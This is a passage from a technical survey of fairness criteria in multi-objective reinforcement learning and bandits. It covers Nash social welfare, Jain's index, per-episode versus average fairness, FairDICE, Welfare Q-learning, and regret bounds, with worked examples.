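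An exponent of wᵢ guarantees objective i a fraction wᵢ of its maximum, by the same argument that guarantees each objective 1/n when the exponents are equal. Units still don't matter, because multiplying a return by a constant multiplies the score by a constant. When the returns belong to different people, however, unequal exponents violate anonymity and need a reason, such as one neighbourhood having more residents than another.

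A designer can also introduce exponents by accident. If the reward vector lists objective 2 twice, perhaps because two sensors measure the same thing, the product becomes R₁ × R₂². The Nash-optimal x rises from 0.583 to 0.889, and the first objective's return falls from 1.833 to 1.222. The policy with the highest Jain's index stays at x = 0.4, and so does the max-min policy, since repeating an objective doesn't change which return is lowest.

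Counting the same return twice is correct if two different people happen to receive it. If the two entries measure one goal, giving each an exponent of 1/2 restores the original choice. Partial overlap is harder to correct. A robot's energy use and wear often rise together without being the same thing, so the designer has to judge how much weight to give the pair.

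## Should a policy be fair on average or in every episode?

The scores so far for the two-action problem all use returns averaged over many episodes. The Nash-optimal policy has average returns of (1.833, 2.75), but each episode yields either (1, 4) or (3, 1).

There are two ways to score such a policy. The welfare of average returns, or scalarised expected return, averages each objective's return over episodes and then applies the criterion. Average per-episode welfare, or expected scalarised return, applies the criterion to each episode and then averages the scores. Kim and colleagues apply the logarithm to average returns in *FairDICE*, while Fan and colleagues score each episode. The table shows both versions for four policies, using the geometric mean for Nash social welfare.

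| Probability of A | Nash, average returns | Nash, per episode | Jain, average returns | Jain, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 7/12 | 2.245 | 1.888 | 0.962 | 0.762 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.839 | 1 | 0.774 |
| 0 | 1.732 | 1.732 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only one choice per episode, each per-episode score is a weighted average of the scores of A and B, so choosing randomly never beats always taking the higher-scoring option. Always taking A, which is also the utilitarian policy, maximizes per-episode Nash social welfare, while always taking B maximizes the per-episode Jain index.

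Longer episodes make it easier to balance the objectives within each episode. If each episode had two choices, taking each action once would give returns of (4, 5), with a geometric mean of 2.24 per choice, only 0.4% below the best score for average returns. With twelve choices, taking A seven times and B five times would match the best score exactly in every episode.

### Jensen's inequality

In the table, the per-episode Nash score is never higher than the score for average returns. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any concave function. For the logarithmic form, it follows from the fact that log y is never more than y − 1. Let m be an objective's average return and R its return in one episode. Setting y = R/m gives

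log R ≤ log m + (R − m)/m.

If we average both sides over episodes, the last term disappears, because R averages to m. The average of log R is therefore at most log m, and summing over the objectives gives the result. The geometric mean is also concave, so the same argument works with a tangent plane instead of the tangent line.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a sure outcome just below (0.5, 0.5), say (0.49, 0.49). The coin flip's average returns are (0.5, 0.5), so the Nash welfare (geometric mean) of average returns is 0.5 for the coin flip and 0.49 for the sure outcome. But each flip leaves one user with nothing, so the coin flip's welfare is 0 in every episode. Jain's index for the coin flip is 1 on average returns and 0.5 in every episode, while for the sure outcome it is 1 on both measures.

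Fairness on average and fairness in every episode can favor different policies even when no return is zero. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, compare an even mixture of two actions with a third action. The mixture scores higher on the product of average returns, 25 to 16, but lower on the product of returns within each episode, 9 to 16. Returns of (9, 1) and (1, 9) for the two mixed actions and (4, 4) for the third would fit these scores.

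Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to Jain's index, because the index isn't concave. If half of the episodes return (1, 1) and half return (9, 0), the average index is 0.75, but the index of the average returns is 0.60. However, if every episode meets a floor on the index, the average returns also meet it, because the set of return vectors that meet the floor is convex.

The plain product isn't concave either, so the form of Nash social welfare now matters. Suppose one policy returns either (1, 1) or (5, 5) with equal probability, and another always returns (3, 3). The average product is 13 for the first and 9 for the second. The average geometric mean is 3 for both. The average sum of logarithms is log 5 for the first and log 9 for the second. The three forms always rank policies the same way when applied to average returns, but averaging them over episodes gives three different rankings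 here, even though the two objectives do equally well in every episode. The rankings differ because the forms treat risk differently. Peng and colleagues point out that a concave function expresses risk aversion even when there is only one objective.

The average logarithm also doesn't depend on whether the objectives do badly in the same episodes or in different ones, because it is the sum of each objective's average logarithm. A coin flip between (1, 3) and (3, 1) scores log 3, and so does a coin flip between (1, 1) and (3, 3), although only the first gives unequal outcomes within an episode. The average geometric mean is 1.73 for the first and 2 for the second, so the geometric mean is the better form to average for fairness within each episode.

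### The taxi and the coin

If only average returns matter, the Nash-optimal policy for Peng and colleagues' robot taxi is to flip a fair coin each morning between the two extreme plans, (3, 0) and (0, 2). Its average of (1.5, 1) dominates the balanced plan's (1, 1). But each day one neighbourhood gets no taxi, so the daily geometric mean is 0 with the coin, compared with 1 under the balanced plan. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that such variable behaviour won't suit every use.

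The result also depends on what counts as an episode. Over two days, the balanced plan gives (2, 2), with a geometric mean of 2, while alternating between the extremes gives (3, 2), with a geometric mean of 2.45. The coin has the same average rides as alternation, but half the time it sends the taxi to the same neighbourhood on both days, so its geometric mean averages only 1.22. Anyone willing to wait two days for a fair share should prefer alternation to the other two. Even over a week, the coin has a 1 in 64 chance of leaving one neighbourhood without any rides.

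### Why per-episode fairness needs memory

To alternate, the taxi must remember where it went yesterday. Fan and colleagues show how much memory can matter with an example involving n users. First, one user, picked at random, gets a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state regardless of who was picked, and chooses one user to leave out while all the others get 1. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that user ends with 0 and the geometric mean is 0.

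A policy that depends only on the current state can't take into account which user received the first reward. Whatever probabilities it uses, it leaves out that user with probability 1/n, so its average per-episode welfare is 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 users. A policy that remembers the first reward always achieves a welfare of 1.

Welfare computed from average returns does not show this difference. If the agent chooses whom to leave out uniformly at random, each user gets an average of 1/n from the first step and (n − 1)/n from the second. Each user's average return is therefore 1, as it is under the policy with memory.

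Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when welfare is computed from average returns, some memoryless random policy is always as good as any policy with memory. Average returns depend only on the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. For any policy with memory, we can build a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure and therefore the same average returns. In episodes of fixed length, this requires the state to include the number of steps left.

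In later work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues report that remembering past rewards makes policies fairer, even though fairness is measured on average returns. The 2020 result implies that memory can improve fairness on this measure only by replacing random choice or by making up for imperfect learning.

Peng and colleagues prove that the current state, the rewards accumulated so far and the number of steps left are enough for a policy to maximize per-episode welfare. For example, suppose an agent can finish an episode with a further (1, 1) or a further (10, 0). If neither objective has earned any reward yet, (1, 1) gives the larger product. But if the second objective has already earned 10, the final returns are (1, 11) or (10, 10), and the second option is better because its product is 100 rather than 11. Keeping track of all possible accumulated rewards is one reason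 the per-episode version is harder to compute.

### Taking turns or sharing each time

Three policies with two objectives show what each criterion leaves out. The first always yields returns of (1, 4), the second yields (1, 4) or (4, 1) with equal probability, and the third always yields (2.5, 2.5).

- Per-episode Nash social welfare is 2 for both the first and the second, so always favouring the same person counts as no worse than taking turns.
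- The Nash social welfare of average returns is 2.5 for both the second and the third, so taking turns counts as no worse than sharing equally every time.

If the same two people take part in every episode, the first of these failures seems worse, because someone who always gets the smaller share has a complaint that someone who gets it half the time doesn't. If each person takes part in only one episode, the second failure is worse, because the person who gets 1 has no later episode in which to get 4.

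In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) favor fairness on average. They argue that per-episode welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two criteria differ, but it doesn't show which one is fair. They also claim that the best policy for average returns depends on rewards already received, which conflicts with the 2020 result unless random policies are ruled out. The example of the person who always gets 1 is a better argument for their position.

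A combined criterion can distinguish all three policies. The framework in Kim, Suh and colleagues' paper applies one function to each episode's returns, averages the results and then applies a second function. With the square root as the first function and the geometric mean as the second, always favouring one person scores 1.41, taking turns scores 1.5 and sharing every time scores 1.58. The drawback is having to choose and justify a second function.

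### When do averages make sense?

*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes a rule of thumb from Roijers and colleagues. Averages are appropriate when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate across episodes, and per-episode welfare is appropriate otherwise.

Even when recipients take part in many episodes, a good average serves them well only if they can carry benefits over from one episode to the next. A household that gets a month's pay in one day can spread it over the month, but a patient can't do the same with a day's pain relief.

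Hayes and colleagues describe a daily journey on which the traveller cares about time, cost and comfort. The traveller may want these to balance over several months, or may want each trip to be tolerable on its own. The choice is easier for a course of medical treatment. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes that patients care about their own cure and side effects, not the average over all patients. A policy that cures half of them with terrible side effects and leaves the rest untreated could look balanced on average.

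Very short episodes can make the per-episode criterion useless. Fan and colleagues imagine an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. It buys one dessert a week, and members who dislike it get nothing. If an episode is one week, every policy therefore has a per-episode Nash score of 0. Fairness here depends on who got their favourite in previous weeks, so the episode has to cover many weeks, or the criterion has to use averages.

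The per-episode criterion can also be too cautious. *A Demonstration of Issues* discusses a simulated space-trading task in which the user wants the mission success rate to stay above a threshold. If that requirement applies to each episode, every mission must succeed. Only the safest policy achieves this, and it is much worse for what the user wants.

A policy gets the benefit of a fair lottery only if it sticks to the result, but a plan with the best average at the start may no longer look best halfway through. Suppose the taxi's coin sends it to the second neighbourhood, where it arrives with two slots left. The original plan is to give two rides there. If the taxi instead recalculates the best average for the rest of the day, it should go back half the time to give one ride in the first neighbourhood. A taxi that always recalculates at that point averages (1.75, 0.5), with a product of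 0.875 instead of 1.5. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer give an example of the same inconsistency with discounted rewards and generalised Gini welfare.

### Deliveries to households

*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) argues for fairness in every episode. In its main example, several agents deliver a limited stock of goods to different types of household, and each type should get the same proportion every time. This is clearly right for emergency supplies, because a household that goes short now can't wait for a later delivery. It is harder to see why each delivery must be equal if the same households receive storable goods every week.

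They also describe a small game in which two agents each choose a or b. If both choose b, the returns are (5, 5). If only the first chooses a, they are (0, 11), and if only the second does, they are (11, 0). If both choose a, they are (1, 1). An even mixture of the two lopsided outcomes averages (5.5, 5.5), which is better than (5, 5), but one objective gets nothing in every episode.

That mixture requires the agents to act on the same coin flip. If each independently chooses a with probability p, both average returns are 5 + p − 5p², which is at most 5.05. Mixing therefore loses almost all of its advantage when the agents can't coordinate their random choices.

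Chouaki and colleagues admit that per-episode Nash social welfare can select a policy that is Pareto-dominated on average. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a safe action always leads to (10, 10), while a gamble leads to (0, 20) or (20, 1) with equal probability. The gamble averages (10, 10.5), which dominates (10, 10), but its per-episode geometric means are 0 and 4.47, compared with 10 for the safe action. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether policies should be compared by their average returns, since neither outcome of the gamble dominates (10, 10). Chouaki and colleagues suggest replacing Pareto dominance with stochastic dominance, which compares the full distributions of returns.

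In one delivery experiment, each agent chose its actions using the rewards accumulated so far. One version used the whole fleet's rewards, which agents often can't observe during a delivery. Another used only the agent's own rewards, and was equally fair and more efficient. The method matched the fairness of a single controller for the whole fleet and did better than giving each agent its own objective. These comparisons show that agents can learn per-episode fairness without central control, but not how much fairer the result is than a policy trained on averages, because neither the single controller nor the agents with separate objectives were trained that way.

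### Fairness to whom in a bandit problem?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know at first. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) distinguishes two meanings that researchers give Nash social welfare in this setting.

In the first meaning, every choice affects the same group of users, as in Ahmed and Ghasemi's example of background music in a shared workplace. They multiply the users' average scores, which gives the welfare of average returns. If two people like different genres and each gets nothing from the other's, choosing between the two genres at random each day is optimal, even though each day one of them gets nothing from the music.

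In the second meaning, a different person arrives in each round, and the product multiplies rewards across rounds. Nash regret is the average reward of the best arm minus the geometric mean of the rewards over all rounds. Each round has only one reward, so fairness can only be judged across rounds, by whether some people get much worse treatment than others while the learner finds out which arm is best.

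The order of averaging matters here too. Suppose two drugs have average benefits of 0.9 and 0.1, and a doctor who doesn't know which is better flips a coin for each of two patients. Each patient's expected benefit is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the two expected benefits is also 0.5. But if we first take the geometric mean for each possible sequence of treatments, we get 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. Ghosh argues that clinical trials call for the second calculation, because nobody can rerun a trial to even out its results.

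Ghosh proves that this stricter standard makes little difference to regret in the long run. With k arms and T rounds, a suitable algorithm has a regret of at most about √(k log T / T), which matches the rate for the older measure up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm begins by trying the arms in turn, because random trials would give every patient a reasonable expected benefit but wouldn't guarantee a reasonable sequence.

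The result requires every arm to have a positive average reward. If one drug has no benefit, giving it to a single patient makes the geometric mean for the whole sequence 0, however well thousands of others do. So no algorithm that may try every arm can bring the regret down to zero in all such problems. The older measure avoids this because it averages over the learner's random choices before multiplying.

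Even Ghosh's version scores each patient by the average benefit of the drug they received, not by whether they recovered, so a patient who got the best drug and didn't recover counts as well treated. This is reasonable for judging the doctor's choices, because the doctor can't control a patient's luck. If the score used actual recoveries, counted as 1 or 0, a single failure would make the whole score 0.

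## How is a policy trained for these criteria?

The difficulty of training a policy for Nash social welfare depends mainly on whether the criterion applies to average returns or to each episode. For average returns, the best policy solves a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods handle well. When the criterion applies to each episode, even approximating the best policy can be computationally intractable.

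### A convex problem for average returns

For average returns, it helps to choose the occupancy measure first and then derive the policy from it. The occupancy measure d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted and all the frequencies scaled to sum to 1. On this scale, objective i's average return is the sum of d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, where rᵢ is the objective's reward, so the return is linear in d.

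Not every list of frequencies belongs to a policy. In each state s, the frequencies must satisfy

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The left side is how often the policy is in s. The right side is how often it starts there plus how often it arrives there from other steps. These equations are linear, so the frequencies that satisfy them form a convex set. The sum of the logarithms of the average returns is a concave function of d, so a method that keeps climbing can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. The best policy then takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

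Kim and colleagues note that with a single state this resembles the Eisenberg–Gale program, which economists use to compute fair and efficient market equilibria.

The solution also produces a weight for each objective. Suppose we introduce a separate variable kᵢ for each return and maximise log k₁ + … + log kₙ, requiring each kᵢ to equal its return. Each requirement has a Lagrange multiplier μᵢ, which is the objective's weight and measures how much welfare would rise if that return were slightly higher. At the optimum, μᵢ is the slope of the logarithm, 1/kᵢ, so objectives with lower returns automatically get larger weights.

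### Why the right weights are not enough

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the two-action problem from the running example. The Nash-optimal returns are 1.833 and 2.75, so the weights are 0.5455 and 0.3636. Both actions score 2 under these weights, which have the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.4, the weights at which every policy ties.

The tie follows from the proportional-fairness condition, which limits the sum R₁/R₁* + … + Rₙ/Rₙ* to at most n. This sum is the weighted score, and the Nash-optimal policy scores n, so it is always among the best policies for its own weights. If it mixes two policies, both must also score n, because their scores average to n and neither can exceed it.

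A search that trains one policy for each setting of the weights can therefore miss the Nash-optimal policy. Except at the weights where policies tie, training leads to always taking A or always taking B. Where they tie, training may return any of the tied policies, not necessarily the Nash-optimal one.

The convex problem has no such tie between different return vectors, because the logarithm is strictly concave. More than one policy can still be optimal, although Kim and colleagues state that the solution is unique. For example, if a third action always gave returns of (11/6, 11/4), always taking it would give the same average returns as taking A with probability 7/12 and B otherwise. Both policies would be Nash-optimal, but only the first would give those returns in every episode.

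A natural training method is to compute the weights 1/Rᵢ from the current policy's returns, find the best policy for those weights, and repeat. In the running example, this method alternates endlessly between always taking A and always taking B. After always taking A, the weights are 1 and 0.25, so B scores higher, by 3.25 to 2. After always taking B, the weights are 1/3 and 1, so A scores higher, by 4.33 to 2.

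The method works if the weights come from the average returns of all the policies chosen so far. The choices are then A, B, A, B, A, B, A, A, B, A, B, A. Seven of the twelve are A, which is exactly the Nash-optimal fraction. In a problem with many states, we would average the occupancy measures, or pick one of the past policies at random before each episode.

### Learning the weights from recorded data

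FairDICE solves the convex problem by offline learning, without a model of the environment or further trials. This creates two difficulties. First, estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data are unreliable, and a policy trained on them may exploit the errors. Second, the problem uses the logarithm of each objective's average reward, which cannot be estimated correctly by averaging the logarithms of single rewards. If 70% of the records in the running example take A, the average logarithm of the first objective's reward is 0.33, but the logarithm of its average reward is 0.47.

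To address the first difficulty, Kim and colleagues subtract a penalty for departing from the data. Let w(s, a) be the frequency of the state-action pair (s, a) under the new policy divided by its frequency in the dataset. The penalty is β times the average of f(w) over the data, where f is strictly convex and zero at w = 1. One choice is f(w) = (w − 1)²/2. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

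The variables kᵢ solve the second difficulty. The logarithm now applies to a single number, and the data serve only to estimate weighted averages of rewards. The balance conditions also have multipliers, one for each state, which Kim and colleagues write as ν(s). Given μ and ν, the best values of the other variables follow from short formulas:

- kᵢ = 1/μᵢ
- w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/β), for the f above

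Here e(s, a) is the weighted reward μ₁r₁ + … + μₙrₙ, plus γ times the average of ν over possible next states, minus ν(s). Since ν(s) estimates the policy's return from state s, e(s, a) measures how much better or worse than expected the action is. Actions that are better than expected get weights above 1.

Substituting these formulas leaves a loss that depends only on μ and ν. Apart from a constant, it is

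(1 − γ) × average ν(first state) + β × average f*(e/β) − (log μ₁ + … + log μₙ).

The second average is over the dataset, and f*(y) is the largest value of wy − f(w) over all w ≥ 0. Without the last term, training could reduce the loss by shrinking all the weights towards zero. The logarithms prevent this because −log μᵢ grows without limit as μᵢ approaches zero.

The final step turns the ratios w into a policy. With few states and actions, one can calculate the policy's probabilities from the dataset's frequencies multiplied by w. For robots with continuous movements, FairDICE uses weighted behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each record by w. A second network represents ν, and training alternates between updating the policy and updating μ and ν. FairDICE extends OptiDICE, a single-reward method, and adds only one number per objective.

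Kim and colleagues worked through the two-action problem with a β of 1 and a dataset in which 70% of the records have action A. The learned weights are 0.5959 and 0.3352, and the policy takes A with probability 0.661, between the Nash-optimal 0.583 and the dataset's 0.7. In a dataset of 100 records, each of the 70 with action A counts as 0.944 of a record and each of the 30 with action B counts as 1.13 records, so the imitation step trains on the equivalent of about 66 records with A and 34 with B.

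### How the penalty restores agreement

Suppose we fix these two weights and train an ordinary linear policy with the same data penalty. Action A has a weighted reward of 1.937 and B has 2.123, so without the penalty the policy would always take B. But each further step away from the dataset's 70% adds more penalty than the last, and at x = 0.661 the penalty added by another step equals the reward it gains. FairDICE finds the same policy.

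Kim and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A strictly convex penalty gives the linear problem a unique solution, and at the optimum both problems satisfy the same equations. In principle, a search over weights could therefore find the fair policy, but each set of weights would require training a new policy, and the number of sets to try grows quickly with the number of objectives.

The agreement is also sensitive to small changes in the weights when β is small. At β = 1, raising the first weight by 1% while keeping the other fixed lowers the linear policy's probability of A only from 0.661 to 0.658. At β = 0.01, the same increase lowers it from 0.586 to 0.356. The weaker penalty brings the FairDICE policy closer to the true Nash optimum, but matching it with a linear policy then requires very precise weights. FairDICE avoids the search for these weights by learning them together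 with the policy.

### Why per-episode welfare is hard

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising per-episode Nash social welfare is hard by turning a known hard problem into a policy problem. The known problem is to divide m indivisible items among n people, each of whom values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. In the policy problem, each item is a state and each person is an action. Taking action i in the state for item j gives the item to person i and raises that person's return by the item's value to them. The process then moves to the next item.

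An episode's return vector lists the value of each person's bundle, so a near-optimal policy also gives a near-optimal division. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that, for some constant factor above 1, it is NP-hard to find a division whose Nash social welfare is within that factor of the best. Finding a policy within that factor is therefore also NP-hard, even though this environment is deterministic.

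Balancing average returns is easier than balancing the returns in each episode, because a policy that chooses randomly can in effect split an item. Giving someone a house with probability 0.5 counts the same as giving them half of its value. Randomizing doesn't help balance a single episode, because one person still gets the whole house.

Even with two people, the per-episode problem requires planning, because always helping whoever is behind can give a lower product. Suppose five items are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to both people. The best division gives one person 8 and 7 and the other 6, 5 and 4, so both get 15 and the product is 225. Giving each item in turn to whoever has less leads to totals of 17 and 13, with a product of 221.

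### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, is a practical method without a guarantee of finding the best policy. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each state and action. In Fan and colleagues' version, each entry Q(s, a) is a vector with one number per objective. Storing only a welfare score would not be enough, because the welfare of past and future rewards together is not the sum of their separate welfares. The algorithm works as follows, with W as the welfare function:

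1. At the start of each episode, set the accumulated reward vector to zero.
2. In state s, after c steps, take the action with the highest W(accumulated reward + γᶜQ(s, a)). With a small probability, take a random action instead, to explore.
3. Observe the reward r and the next state s′. Find the action a* with the highest W(γQ(s′, a)), ignoring the accumulated reward.
4. Move Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
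5. Add γᶜr to the accumulated reward and return to step 2 until the episode ends.

Step 2 lets the agent favour whoever has received little so far. But step 3 estimates future rewards as if the agent's later choices would ignore what it had accumulated by then, and this mismatch can lead to a bad choice.

Suppose the agent can end the episode with (5, 5), or take (0, 10) and move to a state where it can choose between (1, 1) and (10, 0). The best plan is to take (0, 10) and then (10, 0), for a geometric mean of 10. But in the second state, step 3 selects (1, 1), because the geometric mean of (10, 0) is zero. Ignoring discounting, the table's estimate for the first step of the best plan is therefore (0, 10) + (1, 1) = (1, 11), which has a geometric mean of 3.3. The agent prefers (5, 5), and more training does not change this.

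Fan and colleagues say that their convergence theorem comes with "no optimality guarantee". If the table converges, each entry gives the average future rewards for taking the corresponding action and then following the table while ignoring accumulated reward. They describe these entries as estimates of a lower bound on what is achievable.

The convergence proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that one round of updates always brings two different tables closer together, but it supports this claim by treating the vector with the highest welfare as if it were highest for every objective separately. Suppose a state offers future rewards of (1, 4) and (4, 1), which have equal welfare. Changing one entry by 0.01 then determines which vector the update passes back and can change the result by 3, so two almost identical tables can end up far apart.

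The algorithm still converges in tasks of fixed length if the state includes the number of steps left and no ties occur. The table entries for the last step settle first, then those for the step before, and so on. With ties, the final table may depend on how the algorithm breaks them.

### Planning with accumulated reward

Peng and colleagues remove the mismatch by making accumulated reward part of the state. Let V(s, R, t) be the best average welfare attainable from state s when the agent has accumulated the vector R and has t steps left. With no steps left, V is simply W(R). Otherwise,

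V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1),

leaving out the discount factor. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. In the example above, V takes into account that the agent arrives in the second state with (0, 10), so it selects (10, 0) and finds the plan with a geometric mean of 10.

A computer can work backwards through this formula, but the number of possible vectors R may be very large. To limit this number, Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, rounds each accumulated return down to the nearest point on a grid. With S states, K actions, H steps, n objectives and a grid spacing of g, the algorithm takes time proportional to about S²K(H/g)ⁿ. Trying every possible history would take time that grows at least as fast as Sᴴ.

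The running time still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, the grid has about 10,000 points for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The algorithm therefore doesn't contradict the hardness result, which concerns problems where the number of people can grow with the number of items.

Peng and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid brings the policy within any chosen error of the best, provided that small changes in return cause only small changes in welfare. Their example of such a welfare function is the sum of log(Rᵢ + 1). For two objectives, 100 steps and an error of 0.1, their formula requires a spacing of 0.00025, or about 160 billion grid points. In their main experiments, they used a spacing of 1 and added 10⁻⁸ instead of 1 to the returns. The smaller constant makes the logarithm 100 million times as steep near zero, so the guarantee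 would require a correspondingly finer grid.

The error from rounding accumulated returns to a coarse grid depends on the rewards. A spacing of 1 loses nothing when the rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting. But if an objective earns 0.9 at every step, rounding its accumulated return down to a whole number after each step keeps it at zero for the whole episode.

The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities as input. For unknown environments, Peng and colleagues propose alternating between exploring rarely tried actions and planning with what the agent has learned. They prove that this also works in time exponential only in the number of objectives, but this version requires the best attainable welfare as an input, and their experiments test only the planning part.

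### How much experience does learning take?

Theorists evaluate a learner by its regret, which is the total welfare it loses over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. Mandal and Gan study the welfare of average returns when the transition probabilities are unknown. Their learner keeps a set of transition probabilities consistent with its experience. Before each episode, it picks the policy that would have the highest welfare under the most favourable probabilities in the set. If that policy yields less welfare than predicted, the learner gains information about where its model was too optimistic.

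With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same symbols as before, the regret is at most about

- nHⁿ⁺¹S√(KT) for Nash social welfare
- H²S√(KT) for max-min welfare and generalised Gini welfare.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth for the product, because some problems force a regret of at least about n(H/2)ⁿ√(SKT).

Most of the difference between these bounds comes from the scale of the scores, not from Nash social welfare being harder to learn. With returns of up to H, the product of n agents' returns can be as large as Hⁿ, while the lowest return is at most H. If we divide each upper bound by the largest possible score, the bound for the product is only n times the bound for max-min welfare. Mandal and Gan also link the exponential growth to the size of the product. All agents do equally well in the problem behind their lower bound, so fairness plays no part in it.

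A small loss after this division is less reassuring when the best attainable returns are small. If five objectives can each reach only a tenth of H, the best product is 1/100,000 of H⁵, so a loss that is tiny relative to H⁵ may equal all of the attainable welfare.

Taking the n-th root of the product changes the regret bounds again. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) studies bandit problems in which every choice affects the same n people. The best achievable regret for the geometric mean grows as T to the power (n − 1)/n, whereas earlier work had achieved √T for the product. The geometric mean is much steeper than the product near zero, so an error in estimating a badly served person's return matters much more. If four people have returns of 1 and the fifth has 0.00001, the product is 0.00001 but the geometric mean is 0.1.

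Recent bandit results also show that the regret rate depends on what the learner can observe. Ahmed and Ghasemi study learners that see only which of two options each user prefers. To measure how much a user likes an option, the learner must compare it with that user's favourite. If everyone else gets nothing from that favourite, the comparison lowers the product of utilities to zero or close to it. They prove that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and their algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

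Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, study several learners that share information over a changing network. Their regret bounds are T to the power 3/4 for Nash social welfare and √T for Pareto regret, which measures how far a choice is from Pareto optimal. They attribute the gap to fairness. That seems too strong, since both are upper bounds and a better algorithm might close the gap. Pareto regret is also much easier to minimize. In the running example, both actions are Pareto optimal, so a learner that always takes B has no Pareto regret.

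Regret rates are better when the product is taken over rounds instead of people. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) studies options described by d features, whose average reward is a weighted sum of those features. Its algorithm has an average regret per round of about d/√T over T rounds, which is the best possible rate. In the first phase, half of the choices aim to gain information and the other half come from a lottery whose average reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best. This lottery keeps the geometric mean from falling close to zero while the learner still knows little.

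The table shows how much more experience each bound requires to cut the average loss to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Result | What the score multiplies | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and Gan | Agents' average returns | 100 times as much |
| *No-Regret Learning* | People's average rewards, then the n-th root | 10ⁿ times as much |
| Ahmed and Ghasemi | Users' average scores, learned from comparisons | 1,000 times as much |
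| Wang and Xu | Agents' average rewards, learned over a network | 10,000 times as much |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Average rewards in successive rounds | 100 times as much |
| Ghosh | Average rewards in successive rounds, within each run | 100 times as much |

### Jain's index as a reward

Researchers mostly use Jain's fairness index to score finished policies, not to train them. Maximising the index alone can teach a policy to throw away reward. Standard algorithms also maximise a sum of rewards from single steps, and the index is not such a sum. Nor is the index concave, so FairDICE can't use it as its objective, and Kim and colleagues only report it. *Communication-Enabled Deep Reinforcement Learning to Optimise Energy-Efficiency in UAV-Assisted Networks* (2022) simulates eight drones serving 400 people in Dublin, and its evaluation measures also include a fairness index, along with energy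 use and the number of connected users.

Some work on drones puts Jain's index into the reward. In *3D UAV Trajectory Design and Frequency Band Allocation*, Ding, Gao and Shen (2020) train a drone that acts as a flying base station for people on the ground. The drone has a limited battery and must decide where to fly and how to divide its bandwidth. If it were trained only to deliver as much data as possible, it might hover near a few users and neglect the others, so they maximise "fair throughput" instead. In each time slot, they multiply the total data rate by Jain's index of the data each user has received so far, and they add up the results over the flight.

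They compute the index from each user's share of the total. They adapt this idea from *Energy-Efficient UAV Control for Effective and Fair Communication Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), where the aim was to increase how long each area has coverage. *Energy-Efficient UAV Movement Control for Fair Communication Coverage* (2022) reports a newer learning method that outperformed two earlier ones on fairness, coverage and energy use in simulations. These comparisons test whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of putting fairness into the reward.

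In the running example, Jain's index times the total return is highest when the probability of A is about 0.493, which gives returns of about (2.01, 2.48). This lies between the equal-returns policy at 0.4 and the Nash-optimal policy at 0.583. Multiplying the index by the total fixes how much evenness can be traded for a larger total, so (10, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) both score 5. Nash social welfare is zero at (10, 0), so it ranks any policy with two positive returns higher.

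Fair throughput also depends on the order of service. Suppose a drone delivers one unit of data per slot to one of two users. If it serves them in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, the index after each slot is 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, which adds up to a score of 2.9. If it alternates, the score is 3.4, although both users end with two units either way. Rewarding alternation makes sense if people need a connection throughout the flight, but not if they are only waiting for a large download to finish. The drone also has to keep track of how much each user has received, because the reward for the same action in the same place depends on those totals.

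Multiplying the index by the total makes the policy less likely to throw away reward, but doesn't rule it out. If every user's data rate is constant, fair throughput is the index times the total rate times the length of the flight. Raising one user's rate never lowers this score with up to four users, but it can with five. If four users have a rate of 1 and the fifth has 2, the index times the total is 5.4. Raising the fifth user's rate to 6 lowers it to 5, although no user's rate has fallen. Multiplying by the square of the total instead would prevent this for up to nine users, but not for ten or more.

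## How do fair and utilitarian policies compare when learned from fixed data?

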